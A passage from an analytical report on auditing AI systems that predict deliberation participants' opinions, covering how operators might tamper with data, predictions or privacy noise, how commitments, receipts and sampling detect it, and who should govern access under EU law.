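Bicakci suggests combining these methods by running the language model in an enclave and using multiparty computation for sensitive steps such as adding up scores. In an audit, ten deliberation operators could likewise each check their predictions in their own enclave and then combine the error counts across three independent servers, so no single machine would hold all their participants' responses.

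## Can an auditor catch an operator who tampers with the data, the model or the results?

A secure enclave can show that an agreed program ran on a particular table, but the operator fills in the table. An operator that wants a better score, or a different outcome for the deliberation, can cheat in several ways:

- It can drop participants whose opinions the model got wrong, or invent participants whose opinions it gets right.
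- It can give the auditor a better model than the one the platform uses.
- It can change only the predictions that decide the outcome.
- It can report a false result and blame any discrepancy on privacy noise.

### Forty changed predictions

Suppose a platform has to choose between two statements, and its model predicts whether each of 2,000 participants supports each one. Statement A has 30 fewer predicted supporters than statement B. The operator prefers A, so it changes 40 predictions about A from "disagree" to "agree", and A wins by 10.

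Suppose also that the auditor can test the predictions against everyone's real response to A. Without tampering, the model would be wrong about 20 per cent of participants, or 400 people, and equally likely to err in either direction. The auditor takes the number of people the model wrongly counted as supporters and subtracts the number it wrongly counted as opponents. Before any tampering, this net error averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.2) = 20. Changing 40 predictions from opposition to support raises it by 40, whether or not the original predictions were right. That is 2 standard deviations, just above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the auditor has about an even chance of detecting the tampering.

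Privacy noise lowers that chance. One participant can change the net error by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 14. Together with the ordinary error this makes about 24.5, and the shift falls to 1.6 standard deviations. It falls further if only some participants have responded to A:

| Real responses to A | Noise | Shift in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
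| 2,000 | None | 2.0 | 52% |
| 2,000 | ε = 0.1 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 500 | None | 1.0 | 17% |
| 500 | ε = 0.1 | 0.6 | 9% |

The ordinary error rate is a worse guide than the net error, because tampering can lower it. An operator that has seen the real responses can cut the error rate from 20 per cent to 18 by correcting the predictions for 40 people who support A but whom the model had counted as opponents. A still wins unfairly, because the operator doesn't correct the predictions for the 200 people wrongly counted as A's supporters, and only the net error shows this imbalance.

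An audit that leaves out statement A will show no sign of tampering. If an auditor tests 20 randomly chosen statements from the 128 in a median Polis conversation, the chance of including A is 16 per cent. Testing all 128 is not much better, because about six untampered statements would pass the threshold by chance and A would not stand out among them. The auditor should therefore single out the statements that decided the result, here A and B.

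An honest operator could also have picked the wrong winner here. If the model's errors about the two statements are unrelated, the difference between their net errors has a standard deviation of 28, so a predicted lead of 30 is weak evidence of which statement has more support. When the predicted lead is that small, the platform should ask the participants.

### Meta's noisy compliance reports

Meta has reported noisy figures about its own system to an outside reviewer under a court settlement. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing adverts. In June 2022 Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System that would make the audience for each housing advert more like the group of users eligible to see it.

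The settlement measures success by an advert's "variance". This is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the advert's views and its share of all advert views among eligible users over the previous 30 days. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which men and women should each account for 50 per cent of views but account for 40 and 60 per cent, so the variance is 10 per cent. By 2024, the targets required a variance of 10 per cent or less by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing adverts with over 1,000 views, and by race for 81 per cent of them. Meta does not record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

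Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months Meta sends Guidehouse the totals for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculates the variances. In the first review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), Guidehouse's results matched Meta's to the decimal place on every target. This confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse has no access to individual records from the live system and runs no test adverts, so it can do little to check whether the totals are true.

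Guidehouse examined the noise that Meta adds to the counts by race. It invented users and adverts, had Meta process them 30 times with noise, and compared the results with its own calculation without noise. With noise, the share of adverts with a variance of 5 per cent or less fell from 54.2 per cent to 32.9 per cent. One advert's variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent across the 30 runs on the same data. In this test the noise made Meta look worse, partly because nearly a third of the invented adverts were within a percentage point of the threshold.

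A later test in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that noise changed the share of adverts meeting either threshold by less than one percentage point. It also found that Meta replaces a count with zero when noise makes it negative, which can make Meta's results look better by lowering the variance of adverts with few views. Guidehouse judged the practice reasonable and concluded that it did not affect Meta's compliance.

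Imana and colleagues report that Meta disclosed neither ε nor how often it adds noise, even to the reviewer, Guidehouse. Guidehouse may have known more than this suggests, because its 2024 report refers to a January 2023 compliance agreement that defines the noise settings. Outside researchers, however, could not find the values in Meta's documentation. Imana and colleagues warn that Meta could therefore attribute any deviation they observed to noise, but they do not accuse Meta of having done so.

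The chance that Laplace noise moves a count by t or more in either direction is e^(−εt). Suppose an auditor has good evidence that a model was wrong 420 times, but the operator reported 400. At ε = 1, the chance of noise of 20 or more is about two in a billion, so the operator cannot plausibly blame noise. At ε = 0.1, the chance is 14 per cent. An operator that never disclosed ε could claim it had used 0.1.

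Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the system as respecting people's privacy. In a passage that Guidehouse quotes, Meta says the noise is meant to prevent anyone from exposing or re-identifying people while still allowing analysis of totals. Imana and colleagues find this unconvincing, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can apply the public method of estimating race. Their objection is weaker for a deliberation, where no public formula reveals how someone voted, so the operator has good reason to add noise. The operator still has no reason to hide how much noise it adds.

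Imana and colleagues also tested Meta's system themselves by placing pairs of real adverts, one with the system switched on and one without. The system reduced variance, but the adverts reached fewer people for the same money. Guidehouse could not have found this drop in reach for the money, because Meta sends it no information about costs. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so showing an advert repeatedly to the same users can help meet the target. The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

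### Half of Facebook's US users were missing

In September 2021 *The New York Times* reported that the US figures in Facebook's URLs data set covered only about half of the company's US users, although Facebook had told researchers that they covered everyone. The Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reproduces part of the report. The figures included only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. This was a much larger fault than the noise Facebook had added to protect the data, and researchers had used the data for two years.

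According to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021), Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Facebook published those figures in August 2021, according to Engadget, so the error came to light within weeks of a second set of figures becoming available. Facebook apologised and said a correction would take weeks.

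The omission seems to have been a mistake, and it made Facebook look worse. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with the corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. The share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 was 7 per cent rather than 10, still well above the figure in their independent sample.

A deliberation auditor can similarly compare the number of participants in the audited table with the number the platform displayed publicly while the conversation was open. This would catch a careless operator, but a dishonest one could alter both figures, so the auditor needs evidence that the operator cannot revise.

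### Fixing the evidence before choosing the questions

A commitment is a published cryptographic fingerprint of data or a model that lets anyone detect later changes. When voting closes, the operator could commit to its model, the model's instructions, every stored prediction, every response and the list of participants. The auditor would choose which statements to test only after the operator had made these commitments. An enclave can check that the data it receives match the fingerprints, so the auditor doesn't need to see the data.

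The order prevents the operator from correcting only the statements it knows the auditor will test. The two sides could choose the statements by a public random draw, such as future lottery numbers, so that neither can steer the choice. If the operator had tampered with ten of 128 statements, a random 20 would include at least one of them 83 per cent of the time. The auditor should also test the statements that decided the outcome, but may not be able to identify them all. For example, in a process that drafts statements one after another, an operator could tilt the predictions against a draft so that it never reached the slate. A random selection might include such a draft.

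If the audit also collects new responses from participants, the operator should commit to its predictions before anybody answers. Otherwise it could look at the answers and replace some of its wrong predictions.

Commitments also allow a much better test for the 40 changed predictions. If the model can repeat its random choices exactly, an enclave can rerun some of its predictions and compare them with the stored ones. An unaltered prediction should come out the same the second time, even if it is wrong about the participant. The operator changed 2 per cent of the predictions about A, so rerunning 150 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that differs. The statistical test had about an even chance of detecting the changes and needed real responses from all 2,000 participants.

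This test fails if the operator biased the model itself, for example by adding an instruction to assume that undecided people support A. The rerun would then reproduce the bias. The auditor would have to read the instructions or go back to comparing the predictions with real responses.

A commitment also can't show that the data were true when the operator committed to them. An operator could delete 120 awkward responses the day before and then commit to the shortened table. A commitment doesn't show that the platform used the committed model either. Proving that would require remote attestation for each live prediction.

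### Receipts for participants

Participants can help check whether the committed table is complete. Election researchers have developed ways for voters to do a similar check without revealing their votes. In *Peel and Vote*, Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues propose a paper ballot on which voters peel off the flap beside their chosen candidate and keep it. The flap carries the vote as an encrypted code, which the election authority also publishes. Voters can look up their codes to confirm that the authority recorded their votes, but nobody can read the choice from the code. Before voting, people can test a ballot by peeling off all its flaps, which voids it.

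A deliberation platform could similarly give participants a signed code for each response and publish all the codes. If the operator dropped the responses of 120 people, and one person in 20 checked their codes, the chance that nobody noticed would be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. If it dropped the responses of 40 people, the chance would be 13 per cent. Without the signature, the operator could dismiss a complaint by denying that the person had taken part.

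The calculation assumes that the missing people are as likely to check as anyone else. First visits to Polis are usually short, and an operator could delete the responses of people who never came back. The auditor could reduce this problem by asking a random sample of participants to check.

Receipts can also expose opinions. If a participant keeps the secret random number behind a simple commitment, an employer or a party organiser could demand it and learn how that person voted. *Audit-or-Cast* (Rojjha, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing each commitment through several independent servers, which scramble it before publication. As long as at least one server is honest, the voter can't use the commitment to prove anything to an outsider.

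The servers might alter a vote while scrambling it, so once the scrambled version appears, the voter can either cast it or challenge it. After a challenge, the servers must reveal how they scrambled the vote, and the voter discards the scrambled version and starts again. The servers don't know beforehand which the voter will choose. If voters challenge half the time, a server that alters ten votes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of them is challenged.

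### Participants whose answers the auditor knows

The auditor could also recruit real participants who agree in advance to share a copy of their responses. The operator would not know who they were. If the operator altered or dropped the responses of 6 per cent of participants, a group of 50 volunteers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person affected.

A single mismatch of this kind is strong evidence of tampering, because a recorded vote should match exactly. A wrong prediction about a volunteer is much weaker evidence, because the model would be wrong about ten of the 50 volunteers even without tampering. An operator that changed 40 predictions among 2,000 participants would also, on average, change only one of the volunteers' predictions.

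Like the earlier volunteer panel, these volunteers would be a poor basis for estimating the error rate. This is less of a problem for detecting altered records, as long as the operator can't tell which records belong to volunteers. But they could miss the tampering if the operator altered only the records of a group from which few people had volunteered.

Journalists have used a panel in this way to check a platform's published figures. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) analysed the news feeds of people who had agreed to share them. Ranking websites by how many people had seen them, as Facebook did, gave a top 20 similar to the company's, but ranking them by how often their links appeared put many sensationalist sites above mainstream news. The panel data therefore supported Facebook's figures, but also showed that a different measure would have made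 the platform look worse. An auditor of predicted opinions could face the same problem if an operator reported average error but not error by group.

### Noise that nobody can choose

An operator that adds its own noise can draw it several times and publish the most flattering result. At ε = 0.1, the best of 20 draws would lower the reported number of wrong predictions by about 29, or 1.4 percentage points in an audit of 2,000 people. An auditor could not detect this from the published figure alone, because a single draw could have produced the same figure.

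Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require certification that a company has applied the noise correctly. Rojjha and colleagues, however, write that differential privacy generally rules out cryptographic verification of an election result. Differential privacy does prevent the public from checking an exact total, but an operator can still prove that it added noise by an agreed procedure, if it can't choose the random numbers alone.

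For example, the operator commits to a secret random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.62. The auditor then announces another, 0.71. They add to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33. A standard formula converts 0.33 into Laplace noise of −0.4 at ε = 1, so a true count of 400 wrong predictions becomes 399.6. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the operator used its committed number and the true count. The operator can't control the noise because it committed before seeing the auditor's number. The 0.62 stays secret, so the auditor can't subtract the noise.

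Participants can also manipulate the noise if their own devices add it. In the earlier follow-up survey, each device sends the true answer with probability p and the reversed answer otherwise, and the auditor corrects the total for the reversals. After this correction, a participant who alters their device to always send "agree" counts as p / (2p − 1) supporters, which is 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1.

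Suppose 40 of 2,000 participants disagree with a statement but rig their devices in this way. At ε = 1, they raise its estimated support by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2 points if they lied but let the devices add noise as usual. At ε = 0.1, they raise it by 21 points. The random error at that setting is about 22 points, so the auditor would have little chance of noticing. The auditor also couldn't identify who had rigged their devices, since an unaltered device may send "agree" for someone who disagrees.

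The device and the auditor could generate the random numbers jointly, as the operator and the auditor did above. Participants could still lie about their opinions, but each would count as only one person. A larger ε makes the manipulation less effective but gives the participants' answers less protection.

### Participants who do not exist

Receipts can reveal missing participants but not invented ones, because no real person looks for an invented participant's code. An operator could create participants whose votes match the model's predictions exactly. If the model was wrong about 400 of 2,000 real people, adding 500 fakes would lower the error rate from 20 per cent to 16. Hiding errors about a small group takes far fewer fakes. If the model was wrong about 12 of the 17 members of a minority, adding 23 fakes would lower the group's error rate from 71 per cent to 30.

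Outsiders can create fake participants too. According to The Computational Democracy Project, Polis lets people vote without logging in by default, to make taking part easy. Someone who uses private browser windows can then vote an unlimited number of times, and a person who returns on a new device counts as a new participant. Voting without a login protects anonymity, but it means an auditor can't tell whether 300 rows represent 300 people. Social media logins limit the number of fake accounts but don't prevent them entirely.

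Polis can also issue single-use links to people on an approved list, which its documentation calls "anonymous but verified". If the operator sends out the links, it can send some to itself or record who received which one. An independent body could send them instead and publish the number issued. Neither party could then match names to votes on its own, because the operator would have only the votes and the independent body only the names.

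Corrupt officials can also tamper with electoral rolls by adding invented voters, registering people twice or deleting eligible ones. Publishing the whole roll would let anyone check it, but parties could then use it to profile voters. *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (Agrawal, Jhanwar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that keeps the full roll hidden but lets voters confirm that they are on it. Auditors check a few randomly chosen entries by hand, for example against public records or by visiting addresses.

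A small random sample is enough to find widespread fraud. If 500 of 2,500 participants are fake, checking 14 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Fakes concentrated in a small minority are easier to find by sampling that minority. With 23 fakes among 2,023 participants, 60 random checks would miss all of them about half the time. If those 23 are among the 40 apparent members of a minority, checking four of the 40 at random gives a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

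Agrawal and colleagues accept that auditors will learn the identities of a few voters, because an entry on an electoral roll is not very sensitive by itself. That argument doesn't apply as easily to a deliberation, because participants may want to keep private even the fact that they joined a conversation about a migrant shelter. The person who makes the checks should therefore not see any votes. The system also relies on a national identity scheme, such as Estonia's or India's, to prevent one person from registering twice. A council that required national identity checks for a conversation about a bus route would probably lose many participants.

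### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Election officials have a well-developed method for catching a wrong result, called a risk-limiting audit. They hand-count randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence doesn't appear, they count every ballot. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of letting a wrong outcome stand.

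A deliberation auditor could apply the same idea to statements A and B by asking randomly chosen participants which they support until one was clearly ahead. This would test the outcome directly, so it would work whether the operator had changed the predictions, biased the model or made an honest mistake. The auditor would need few responses if the gap was wide, but would end up asking nearly everyone if it was about 30 supporters in 2,000.

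An election auditor can check paper ballots, which already contain the votes, but some participants won't reply to an auditor and others will have changed their minds. Nolan and colleagues point out that even a risk-limiting audit assumes nobody has altered the ballots in storage, which voters can't verify. Their method uses receipts to address this, but it totals the encrypted votes in batches, and a single missing ballot makes a whole batch impossible to check. With ballot losses just under 0.5 per cent, it can verify 61 per cent of ballots in batches of 100 and 37 per cent in batches of 200. In a follow-up survey where one participant in ten didn't reply, a batch of 100 would almost never be complete.

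## Who should hold the data and decide who may query it?

Several of the checks for tampering need an independent party, for example to send out voting links or confirm that randomly chosen participants exist. People, not the technology, have to decide who that party should be, who counts as an auditor, which groups to examine, how to divide the privacy budget, and what happens after a bad result.

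Suppose an audit finds that the model was wrong about 40 per cent of a religious minority and 15 per cent of everyone else. Somebody must decide whether to publish the finding, whether the deliberation's outcome still stands, and whether the operator has to ask the minority's members directly what they think. If the operator then says it has fixed the model, checking that claim uses more of the privacy budget, so somebody must keep some in reserve.

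### Dividing the privacy budget

Suppose three organisations ask to audit a conversation of 10,000 people. A student union wants the error rate for 1,000 students, a tenants' association wants it for 300 renters, and a disability charity wants it for 60 wheelchair users. Someone could belong to all three groups, so the audits share a total of ε = 1. If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the minimum detectable gaps in percentage points are:

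| How the three audits share ε = 1 | 1,000 students | 300 renters | 60 wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.7 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 0.8 for the students, 0.1 for each of the others | 3.6 | 15 | 68 |
| 0.7 for the wheelchair users, 0.15 for each of the others | 4.4 | 11 | 17 |

The second row shows what could happen if the student union asked first and took most of the budget. The union's test would improve by a tenth of a point, while the charity's would become almost useless. Choosing between the first and third rows is harder, because it depends on whether it matters more to find a large error about 60 people or a smaller one about 300.

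An operator that expects its model to do badly on small groups has a reason to favour large ones when dividing the privacy budget. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore divide it, instead of the company's own staff, who do this at LinkedIn. That person should publish the division before any requests arrive, and needs the power to refuse even reasonable requests, because the software would let an operator grant another ε = 1 next year, bringing participants' total privacy loss to 2.

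### Trustees who answer to the participants

A data trust would give these decisions to trustees with a legal duty to the participants. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed that people pool the rights they already have under data protection law, such as the right to see what an organisation holds about them. Trustees would exercise those rights on the members' behalf and negotiate with organisations that want to use the data. They would owe the members "undivided loyalty", so they could not balance the members' interests against the operator's.

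The trust that Delacroix and Lawrence propose would hold people's legal rights over their data, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether the law treats the data as property. They compare personal data to a river, where each landowner along the bank has some rights to the water but must respect the rights of the others.

Participants would help an auditor by pooling their rights to request their own records. A participant who requests only her own record can learn whether the model was wrong about her, but not whether it was wrong about people like her. Trustees acting for all 2,000 participants could in principle assemble the whole audit table, even if the operator was reluctant. An enclave could hold the data for the trustees and accept only queries they had signed, until the budget ran out.

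Some features of the proposal suit an audit less well. Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims, so that people can choose one and later switch. If a conversation's participants belonged to three trusts and one trust refused the auditor, all of that trust's members would drop out of the audit. They might share the outlook that led them to choose it, and losing them would then bias the result. A trust's loyalty to participants also doesn't settle disputes among them, such as how much of the budget the wheelchair users should get.

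There is little experience of running data trusts. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran or worked on data trusts and similar projects. It found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust, but that performing all of them "remains a challenge". Its three case studies, Driver's Seat, Open Humans and MIDATA, are examples of the broader idea of giving people a say over data about them. Driver's Seat was a cooperative of drivers who used their pooled data to improve how they worked. No working data trust appears to handle political opinions, so any claim about how well one would run an audit is a prediction.

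### Who pays, who can refuse and who is liable

The main alternatives differ in who pays, who can refuse a query, and whom participants could sue if something went wrong. The details would depend on the country and the contracts, but in outline:

| Who decides | Who pays | Who can refuse a query | Whom participants could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
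| A data trust | Public or private funders | The trustees | The trustees for breach of duty, and the operator |
| A data cooperative | Its members or funders | The members or their board | The cooperative and the operator |
| A university intermediary | The university or a grant-maker | The university and usually the operator | The university and the operator |
| A regulator | Taxpayers, plus the applicants' universities | The regulator, subject to appeal | The operator or a researcher's university over a leak |

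The operator appears throughout the last column because it collected the opinions and remains responsible for them. Delacroix and Lawrence note that European law lets people complain to a data protection authority and claim compensation for non-financial harm. But a lawsuit can't make leaked political opinions secret again.

Letting the platform's operator hold the data and decide who may query it is the cheapest option and the easiest to abuse. Paying an outside reviewer, as Meta does, adds a check on the calculations, but the operator still decides what the reviewer sees. The operator could instead pay a fixed fee into a fund and let someone else choose the auditor.

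The members of a cooperative own it and could vote on each request. That could work for a trade union or a tenants' association that holds regular deliberations. It would work badly for a typical Polis conversation, because few visitors would stay to run an organisation. A majority could also vote to use the privacy budget for queries that serve its own interests, whereas trustees would owe a duty to the minority too.

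Universities have expertise and some independence, but an intermediary can do little if the company controls the records. Even with Social Science One as the intermediary, researchers used incomplete Facebook data for two years without knowing it. An intermediary for a deliberation platform would need the right to check the list of participants, and it could include that right in its contract with the operator.

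### Europe's attempt to compel access

A regulator can order an unwilling company to open its records. The main test of this approach is Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets "vetted researchers" request data that very large platforms keep private. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also study a systemic risk to the EU, such as harm to elections, civic discourse or equal treatment. A newspaper would not qualify, nor would a consultancy working for the platform.

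The regulator in the country where the platform is based has 80 working days to decide on a request for access. It also chooses the form of access, which can be a secure environment that the data never leave, so a remote query would fit the rules. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial concerns don't automatically entitle it to refuse. According to the law firm Matheson, a platform in Ireland that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law. Tech Policy Press puts the longest possible process, including amendments and mediation, at 175 working days, or close to nine months.

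The European Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the portal for requests opened at the end of October. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying that day for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. The Dutch regulator's opinion was not binding, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven conditions.

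One of the five requests was for proof that the applicants were vetted researchers. They worked full-time at two universities, but had sent documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. The regulator also wanted more detail on data security, independence from commercial interests, the choice of data and time periods, and how the team would publish results without exposing personal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. Universities working together must also agree on who is liable if data leaks. Despite the rejection, they defend strict safeguards for data this sensitive.

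Other applicants had fared no better. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May 2026, all still under assessment. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) quoted a Commission official who said that no researcher had obtained access, although the process was improving. On 16 September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reported from a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS that regulators had still not approved any request for private data.

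Compulsory access could still work despite the delay. The first applicants had little guidance, and the Irish regulator handles most of the large platforms. The Commission has also shown that it will punish companies for obstructing researchers. It fined X, and Tech Policy Press reports that €40 million of the penalty was for failings in access to public data. But an auditor of a deliberation would need much faster decisions, because the median Polis conversation lasts 11 days. Stored votes would still be usable nine months later, but if the auditor wanted to put new statements to the participants, some would have changed their minds and others would no longer reply.

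### Too small for the rules

Article 40 covers only services with an average of more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The threshold counts users across a whole service, but to reach it a deliberation platform would need more than 1,300 conversations as large as the biggest in Gelauff's collection, all in the same month and with no participants in common.

A deliberation hosted by a much larger service could qualify. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms, and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. Researchers could therefore ask for private data about a deliberation on Reddit if they could link it to a systemic risk. A council whose platform only buys predictions from ChatGPT's maker would probably not be covered, because its own service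 is small.

For most deliberations, the contract between the platform's operator and the public body commissioning the work is the practical substitute for a legal mandate. A council could refuse to hire an operator that doesn't accept outside audits. The contract could name who approves queries, set the total ε, and require the operator to act on a bad audit result. The council should not approve the queries itself, because it may prefer one outcome of the deliberation.

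### Political opinions in European law

Small operators are still subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of personal data, including political opinions, unless one of its exceptions applies. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) treat such an exception as separate from the legal basis that all processing needs under Article 6, so a deliberation operator needs both.

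The best-known exception to the ban is explicit consent. Others cover research and matters of substantial public interest, but they depend on further EU or national legislation. Publishing only noisy totals doesn't avoid the ban, because somebody still has to process individual votes to calculate them. Predictions about a person's politics probably fall under the ban, even when they are wrong. In practice, they may get less protection. Delacroix and Lawrence cite two legal scholars who call inferences "economy class" personal data.

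Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act gave a specific permission to use sensitive data for finding bias only to providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation classes bias detection as a substantial public interest, which links it to one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

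The permission, in a new Article 4a of the AI Act, lets an organisation use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and only if other data would not be enough. The text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* mentions synthetic data as an alternative to try. An operator could meet that condition, because synthetic responses can't show how often a model was wrong about real participants. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the organisation must also restrict re-use, apply state-of-the-art security, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

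It is unclear how far this permission helps a deliberation audit, because it concerns biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The operator would have a good argument for relying on it if a model kept mispredicting the views of a religious minority and a council therefore left those views out of a decision. The argument would be weaker if the model were slightly worse at predicting what older people think of park benches. A search for tampering or a check of overall accuracy may not count as bias detection.

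The new rules also give the permission to providers and users of AI systems, not to outside auditors. A remote query fits these rules better than handing over a file, because the operator still processes the data on its own server. The duty to delete is another problem, because once an operator fixes its model and deletes the responses, a second auditor has nothing to check. The trustees or regulator should therefore agree in advance when a bias counts as corrected.

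National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended that legislators clearly define the scope of the permission and keep the test of strict necessity. The final regulation keeps that test.

A separate set of amendments to the GDPR is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The definition matters to an auditor who receives participants' votes as numbered rows without names. If a narrower definition excluded such rows whenever the recipient could not identify anyone, much of the GDPR would not apply to the auditor,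 even though a dozen known votes can be enough to trace a row to a person.

### What to tell participants

Whatever the legal basis, participants should learn about the audit before they cast their first vote. A short notice could read:

> We use AI to estimate how you would vote on statements you have not seen. An independent auditor will test these estimates against some of your real votes. The auditor's program will run on our server, and the auditor will not see your votes. The results may show how accurate our estimates are for groups you belong to. You can opt out of the audit until voting closes.

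A linked page could specify the total ε, whether it protects a whole person or a single vote, who approves queries, and how long the operator keeps the responses. The sentence about groups is important because differential privacy doesn't hide a pattern that many members share. With vague wording, such as a promise of "anonymity", the operator couldn't show later what participants had agreed to.

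Making the audit a condition of taking part would keep the data complete, but it could deter cautious people from joining the deliberation. The audit would then look unbiased because the people it might have missed had never joined.

### How withdrawals change the result

Letting people opt out usually distorts the estimated error rate less than asking them to opt in. In the earlier example of 1,000 participants, 200 of them cautious, the volunteer panel gave an error rate of 16 per cent instead of 20.

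If the audit instead includes everyone except those who opt out, and 30 per cent of the cautious people and 2 per cent of the others do so, the remaining 924 participants give an error rate of about 19 per cent. Whatever the error rate among the 76 who left, the rate for all 1,000 participants must lie between 17 and 25 per cent, compared with 7 to 65 per cent for the volunteer panel. The auditor should publish the number of withdrawals so that readers can work out this range.

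When participants opt out matters more than how many do. If they can see the predictions about themselves before deciding, those whom the model got wrong may be the most likely to leave. If the model makes one prediction for each of the 1,000 participants and gets 200 wrong, the error rate is 20 per cent. If half of those 200 people then withdraw, the measured rate falls to 100 out of 900, or 11 per cent. An operator could encourage these withdrawals by putting a "delete my data" button next to each prediction. The opt-out period should therefore end before the platform shows anyone a prediction.

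A deadline can't prevent every later withdrawal, because the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. An operator that relies on consent would have to leave anyone who withdraws out of future queries, but it need not recalculate results it has already published. Publishing new exact totals would expose the person who left, as it did in the tenants' association. Noisy totals would avoid this but use more of the privacy budget.

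Delacroix and Lawrence point out that medical researchers can sometimes decline a request to erase data. Participants may likewise have less power to remove their records if the operator relies on public interest rather than consent as its legal basis. The operator should explain this at the start instead of offering a choice it may later refuse to honour.

A dishonest operator could also delete responses and claim that the participants had withdrawn. To prevent this, participants could send their withdrawal requests to the trustees, who would tell the auditor how many there were. The operator could commit to each participant's record separately, so that removing one would not change the fingerprints of the others.

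### Access without individual consent

The case for including people who haven't individually agreed is strongest for small groups. If five of a minority's 17 members opt out, the auditor may have too few left to detect even a severe problem, and the model could go on misrepresenting all 17. The operator already uses these people's votes to make predictions, and an audit could protect them from the consequences. Individual consent may also be a weak safeguard, since Delacroix and Lawrence describe many people's choices about their data as "binary, ill-informed consent", and few participants in a four-minute visit will consider what ε means.

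The first objection to allowing audits is that participants gave their opinions for another purpose. Someone who votes on a migrant shelter to influence the council hasn't agreed to help test software. An unexpected audit could make people less willing to speak honestly next time, or to take part at all. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute note that the British government postponed a plan to open up the health records of 55 million people after critics objected that patients had no meaningful say.

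The risks also fall unevenly. Members of a small minority have the most to gain from an audit, but they are the easiest to identify if its protections fail. An auditor's good intentions don't remove that risk, and a majority of participants can't reasonably accept it on the minority's behalf.

The objections are much weaker if the audit releases only a few noisy totals than if it produces a file somebody can read. Including everyone by default is therefore reasonable for such totals if participants knew about it in advance and had a real chance to opt out. Silence isn't explicit consent under the GDPR, so the operator would still need another legal ground, such as the new permission for bias detection. The operator should get a participant's agreement before letting an auditor read their individual votes or interviews, or contact them with new questions.
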